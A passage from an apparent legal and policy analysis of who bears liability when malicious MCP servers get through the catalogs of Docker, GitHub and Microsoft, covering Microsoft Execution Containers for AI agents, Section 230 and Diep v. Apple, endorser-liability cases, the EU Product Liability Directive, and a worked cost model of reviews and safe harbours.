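Remote servers get less protection. The documented command for adding one requires only a web address, and isolating programs on the user's computer has no effect on a program that runs on someone else's. The proxy still lets Windows record and refuse calls, so Windows could stop users' computers from contacting a remote server after someone discovered a problem, even though Microsoft couldn't remove the server.

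Microsoft also lets company administrators turn off local or remote servers, set a minimum security level and read records of what the servers did. As with GitHub's allow lists, the customer still has to decide which servers to trust.

### Microsoft Execution Containers

Microsoft's newer work aims to limit the damage a program can do. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced Microsoft Execution Containers, a software kit for limiting what AI agents can access. The kit offers a range of isolation methods, according to InfoQ's *Windows Platform Security and the Race to Secure AI Agents* (2026). A developer specifies the files or network resources an agent needs, and Windows blocks everything else while the agent runs, as SC Media's *Microsoft introduces execution containers for AI agents* explains.

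Petri's *How Microsoft Execution Containers Define Boundaries for AI Agents* reports that the kit was in preview at the time and that Microsoft had tested it with OpenClaw, a highly autonomous agent. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* presents the kit as part of a platform for agent identity, containment and management.

Servers in the on-device registry run in isolated sessions but can currently reach the internet, a gap that limits on network access could fill. Restricting a weather server to its forecasting service, for example, would make it much harder for the server to send a user's documents to a stranger. It is unclear whether servers in the registry will run under these limits.

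Execution Containers also don't replace the security testing that Microsoft promised in May 2025. Someone still has to decide what each program can access, and a malicious developer can request more access than the program needs.

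## Whether curation can stand in for legal liability

When a malicious server gets past a catalog's checks, victims may never identify its author, the obvious person to sue. The npm user phanpak deleted postmark-mcp and never answered Koi's questions. The company that listed a server is easier to find and more able to pay. Whether it owes users anything depends on what it promised, what its terms exclude and which country's law applies.

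### What the companies promise and disclaim

Docker calls every server in its catalog "verified". But under the subscription agreement that Docker (2026) updated in August, any MCP server a customer enables counts as a third-party product, and Docker gives no warranty for those. The agreement makes no exception for servers that Docker built and signed. Docker also excludes damages for lost data and for the "failure of security mechanisms". It caps its total liability at the fees the customer paid for the relevant service over the previous 12 months. For trial services, which include beta products, the cap is $100 or the fees paid, whichever is greater. Docker still labels the catalog a beta product, so the trial cap may apply.

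Customers also accept responsibility for whatever an AI agent does on their behalf, foreseeable or not. If a malicious server caused a customer's agent to leak a client's files and the client sued Docker, Docker could try to make the customer pay. Docker warrants that it has carried out "reasonable due diligence" on the outside companies behind its own AI features, but it makes no such promise about MCP servers. It applies its website terms, including a limit on liability, to anyone who downloads an image, even without paying or having an account.

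GitHub has promised less and hasn't published what its partnerships team checks. Under its general terms, GitHub offers its service "as is" and accepts no liability for losses from using it. It also specifically disclaims any warranty of security or accuracy, in a clause quoted in ConductAtlas' *GitHub Terms of Service*.

Microsoft promised in May 2025 that its Windows registry would list only servers that met a security baseline. Its page about the registry's command-line tool now warns that the software may change before release and gives no warranty for the information on the page. The disclaimer doesn't cover the servers, so it is weak evidence of what Microsoft would owe a user.

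### Section 230 and a fake wallet app

In the United States, a catalog's main protection is section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. In *Diep v. Apple, Inc.* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied section 230 to an app store that advertised its screening.

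Hadona Diep downloaded Toast Plus from Apple's App Store in March 2021, believing it was a version of Toast Wallet, a genuine cryptocurrency app. She entered the private key that controlled her cryptocurrency and later found the currency gone. She lost about $5,000, and a second plaintiff, Ryumei Nagao, lost about $500,000 (Goldman, 2024, *Ninth Circuit Does More Ninth Circuit Things*). In their suit against Apple, they cited the company's statements that the store was "a safe and trusted place" and that it held every app to the highest standards. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded these statements in its order dismissing the case.

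The appeals court held that section 230 barred seven of the plaintiffs' ten claims. Five, including negligence, were based on Apple authorising Toast Plus, monitoring it or failing to remove it, and the court treated these as publishing decisions. The other two alleged that Apple had failed to use reasonable security procedures to protect users' personal information. The court didn't decide whether a duty to use such procedures is always a publishing duty. It dismissed both claims because the plaintiffs hadn't shown how Apple could have harmed them other than by monitoring or publishing other people's apps.

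The remaining three claims, under consumer protection laws in California and Maryland, were about Apple's statements about its store and review process. Section 230 did not bar them, because Apple had made the statements itself. Apple's terms didn't bar them either. The Ninth Circuit accepted that the terms might limit claims for breach of contract or for some wrongs by third parties, but Apple could not disclaim liability for its own false or misleading statements.

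This was only a partial win for the plaintiffs. They hadn't explained why the statements would mislead a reasonable consumer, or how they had relied on them, but the court let them rewrite those three claims. It took no view on whether Apple had misled anyone. The decision is unpublished, so it doesn't bind later courts. The law is still developing. In July 2026, EPIC's *Brief of the Electronic Privacy Information Center as Amicus Curiae* (2026) supported the plaintiffs in another Ninth Circuit appeal, over casino-style apps on Apple's, Google's and Facebook's platforms.

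If courts treat MCP catalogs the same way, users won't be able to sue Docker for approving a malicious server or for removing it too slowly. They could sue over the word "verified", but they would have to show what was false about it. A specific claim, such as that two AI agents review every update, is much easier to disprove. The law therefore gives catalogs a reason to describe their checks vaguely. GitHub doesn't state its criteria, so users have little to challenge.

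Section 230 may not protect Docker for images it builds itself, because the law covers only information provided by someone else. This question did not arise in *Diep* because Apple had not built Toast Plus. A user could argue that Docker helped create the harmful program, and Docker could reply that it had only packaged another developer's code.

### When an endorser owes care

American courts were deciding what endorsers owe the public long before app stores existed. In the California Court of Appeal's *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp* (1969), a woman bought shoes with the seal of *Good Housekeeping* magazine, slipped on her kitchen floor the same day and was badly hurt. Hearst, the magazine's publisher, charged for use of the seal and told readers that it satisfied itself that advertised products were "good ones". She claimed that Hearst had tested the shoes carelessly or not at all.

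The court held that a company which endorses a product for its own gain must take ordinary care, because it expects buyers to rely on the endorsement. Hearst argued that "good ones" was only an opinion. The court rejected this because Hearst had presented itself as an independent examiner with special knowledge. Hearst also promised a replacement or refund under the seal, but this did not limit what it might owe for an injury. The court let the case continue without deciding whether Hearst had been careless.

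The California Court of Appeal refused to make Hearst liable regardless of fault, because a magazine that tests a sample can't know whether a particular pair has a manufacturing defect. That reasoning is weaker for software, since every copy of an image is identical and a review of one copy applies to all of them. Unlike Hearst, which did not supply the shoes, Docker also supplies the images.

A plumbing case is closer to the day-to-day running of a catalog. *FNS Mortgage Service Corp. v. Pacific General Group, Inc.* (California Court of Appeal, 1994) concerned a nonprofit association that tested plastic pipe, listed approved products and let manufacturers stamp its mark on them. In March 1985 its inspectors found one manufacturer using reprocessed plastic, which the standard prohibited. In May the association suspended the manufacturer's use of the mark for 30 days on pipe that had failed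 tests, but that same month it renewed the listing for a year. Over the next few weeks, a contractor bought the pipe for a 384-unit apartment complex, where it later failed.

The California Court of Appeal relied on section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American common law. Under that section, someone who provides a service to one party, and should recognise that it protects a third party, must take reasonable care. A careless provider is liable for physical harm if the carelessness increased the risk, if the provider had taken over a duty owed to the third party, or if someone relied on the service. The section applies even if the service is free. The court held that the association owed buyers reasonable care in inspecting pipe and in removing bad pipe from its list.

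A catalog does much the same work, but the plumbing case is hard to use against one for two reasons. First, section 324A covers physical harm, which includes damage to property but doesn't obviously include stolen emails or money. *Hanberry* has a similar limit, since a 2021 California decision, excerpted by Alexi, described it as covering a plaintiff "physically injured by a product". Second, Congress passed section 230 two years after the plumbing case, and in *Diep* the Ninth Circuit treated careless inspection and late removal as publishing decisions. A claim about the seal itself, as in *Hanberry*, has a better chance because the seal is the endorser's own statement.

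Courts have also kept both rules narrow. In *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), the California Court of Appeal called *Hanberry* the only reported California decision to hold a publisher liable for a product it advertised. In a 1998 case about silicone research, the California Supreme Court accepted section 324A but found no liability because the company could not have foreseen the physical harm. Someone suing a catalog would have less trouble showing that the harm was foreseeable, since catalogs screen servers precisely because some may be malicious.

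### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software, even if they took every reasonable precaution. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date that the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected in May from 9 December. The directive covers software that runs remotely or on the user's machine, so it can apply to both kinds of MCP server.

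The directive covers a much narrower range of losses. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, property damage, or the destruction or corruption of data. Property used exclusively for work is excluded. The recitals, which explain the directive's aims, also exclude data used for work, even if the owner uses it privately too. Someone could claim the cost of recovering family photos that a server deleted, but a freelancer could not claim for lost client files.

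Most victims of postmark-mcp would have no claim under the directive either. The server copied their emails without destroying them, and the directive doesn't impose liability for privacy violations or purely financial losses. They might still have a claim under data protection law, which the directive leaves unchanged. For stolen cryptocurrency, a court would have to decide whether the theft was property damage or a purely financial loss.

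An online platform that just connects buyers with sellers can be liable only if it lets consumers make contracts with traders and presents the product so that an average consumer would think it came from the platform or from a trader under its control. Even then, it is liable only if the victim asks who supplied the product and the platform fails to identify a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month. GitHub's entries mostly link to other people's projects, and installing a free server may not involve a contract with a trader, so this rule seems unlikely to apply to GitHub often.

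Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity. Putting code in an open repository doesn't by itself make the activity commercial. But a company that builds free code into a commercial product is liable for defects in that code, while the volunteer who wrote it is not.

### Whether Docker is a manufacturer

Under the directive, a manufacturer is anyone who develops or produces a product, or who presents themselves as its maker by putting their name or trademark on it. Docker builds images on its own systems, signs them and marks them "Built by Docker", so a court could reasonably find that Docker produces them. Docker could answer that it only packages the program and that the catalog names the real developer. It would have more trouble arguing that the images are exempt because they are free. The directive covers free products that a company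 supplies as part of its business, and Docker sells subscriptions.

If Docker is the manufacturer, most of its contractual protections don't apply to the harms the directive covers, because the European Union doesn't let companies limit this liability by contract. Docker also couldn't avoid liability by showing that the harmful code arrived in a later update, as long as it controlled the updates. It could still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but that would be hard to argue about a line of readable code that sends copies of email to a stranger.

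A lawsuit might also reveal how well Docker's reviews work. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, which might include the AI agents' reports. If the defendant refuses to comply, the court must presume the product was defective, although the defendant can try to rebut this.

Docker probably faces much less legal risk from community-built images. If it only distributes them, it is liable when it can't identify either a responsible company in the EU or its own supplier. The law could therefore expose Docker to more liability for the images it builds itself, even though they are safer.

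### Reputation, reliance and the cost of screening

The case for leaving vetting to the companies is that they have reputations to protect and engineers who know more than a judge about what makes a server dangerous. Docker, GitHub and Microsoft sell to businesses that would hesitate to buy from them after a publicised attack. Docker's record gives this some support. It cited the postmark-mcp attack when it tightened its checks, although that attack happened on npm, not in Docker's own catalog.

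However, harm only damages a company's reputation when users notice it and trace it to the catalog. Postmark-mcp copied emails without any visible sign. Microsoft opened its Windows catalog, apparently without the security testing it had promised. Damage to a company's reputation also doesn't repay the people who lost money.

Others argue that victims should sue the wrongdoer. NetChoice, a trade group, objected that the *Diep* plaintiffs had sued Apple rather than Toast Plus. NetChoice and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, joined a motion led by Chamber of Progress, another trade group, to file a brief supporting Apple. The malicious developer is the most to blame, but suing is pointless if nobody knows who the developer is, and the catalog is better placed than its users to demand proof of identity before listing a server.

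A more serious objection is that liability may punish the companies that screen. A company that runs an open directory without checking or promising anything faces little liability. A company that screens carefully creates records, and every warning its staff overrode could become evidence against it. Its lawyers might advise it to review less. In Europe, Docker's lawyers might even advise it to stop building images from source, which would remove one of its best protections against tampering.

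Most participants in Song and colleagues' study said that trust signs could make them less watchful, so a label based on weak checks, like Glama's "safe to use", can leave users worse off than no label. A company that attracts customers with such a label should bear some of the cost when the label is wrong, which was the reasoning in *Hanberry*. This supports liability for labels and stated checks more strongly than it supports liability for every bad server in a catalog.

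### An invented example

As a made-up example, suppose 10,000 people install a server that has a 0.1% chance of being malicious. If it is malicious, each person loses $500, for a total of $5 million, so the users' combined expected loss is $5,000. The vendor would also lose $1 million in reputation, an expected loss of $1,000. A review costs the vendor $2,000 and catches half of all malicious servers.

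The review costs the vendor $2,000 and saves users $2,500 on average. It saves the vendor only $500, so a vendor that isn't liable skips it. A vendor that must repay every loss does the review because it avoids $3,000 in expected losses. Even after the review, that vendor still expects to pay $2,500 in compensation and lose $500 from damage to its reputation. Including the review, its expected costs are $5,000, so it drops any server that earns it less than that.

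| Rule | Vendor's expected cost without review | Vendor's expected cost with review | Vendor's choice | Users' expected unpaid loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $1,000 | $2,500 | Skip the review | $5,000 |
| Liability for all losses | $6,000 | $5,000 | Review | $0 |
| Liability only without a review | $6,000 | $2,500 | Review | $2,500 |

Dropping servers can hurt users too. Suppose a server earns the vendor $3,000 and is worth $2 to each of its 10,000 users, or $20,000 in total. If reviewing the server and paying for the remaining harm would cost more than $3,000, a fully liable vendor would drop it, even if the cost were far below $20,000. Charging users or developers more could solve this, but many servers are free.

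The result also depends on how much an incident would damage the vendor's reputation. If that damage cost the vendor more than $4 million, it would carry out the review even without liability. A loss that large may be realistic for Microsoft but not for a small directory. Liability may also fail to prompt a review, because few people would go to court alone over $500. If victims recovered less than 60% of their losses, even a liable vendor would save money by skipping the review.

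### Safe harbours and other middle courses

A safe harbour would protect a vendor from damages if the vendor carried out a stated set of checks. In the example, this is the rule in the table's last row. The vendor does the review and keeps any server that earns more than $2,500, including the useful one it would otherwise have dropped. A duty of reasonable care gives the same result if courts consider the $2,000 review careful enough, but vendors would only find that out in court, whereas a safe harbour tells them the standard in advance.

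The disadvantage is that the standard can become outdated. Suppose a better review costs $3,000, which is $1,000 more than the cheaper one, and catches 90% of malicious servers, saving users another $2,000. A vendor already protected by the cheaper review would gain only $400 in reputation from switching, so it wouldn't switch. A fully liable vendor would gain $2,400, so it would. Someone would have to update the list of required checks often, because AI code review is improving quickly.

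The choice of checks matters too. Outsiders can confirm that an image has a valid signature or that an entry names an exact revision of the source, but they can't easily tell whether a review was any good. A regulator could test reviews by submitting harmless imitations of malicious servers, as Song and colleagues and OX Security did, and withdraw protection from catalogs that accepted too many. Vendors should also lose protection if they ignore their own findings. The pipe association renewed the listing after its inspectors had found the banned plastic. A Docker employee who approved an update without looking into a "high" warning would be in a similar position.

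A lighter option, based on the EU's rule for platforms, would make a catalog owe damages only if it couldn't name a responsible company that the victim could sue. That would give catalogs a strong reason to check identities, and a GitHub account name would no longer be enough. But it wouldn't encourage them to read any code, and it would shut out hobbyists and anonymous developers who write useful servers.

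None of these rules repays users when a vendor has done everything required and a malicious server still gets through, but a compensation fund could. The European Union lets member states set one up, preferably without public money, for victims of defective products who can't recover from anyone liable. In the example, a fee of 25 cents per install would cover the $2,500 of expected losses that remain after a review. Users or developers would have to pay it, because a vendor that paid the fee itself would again drop every server that earned less than $5,000.
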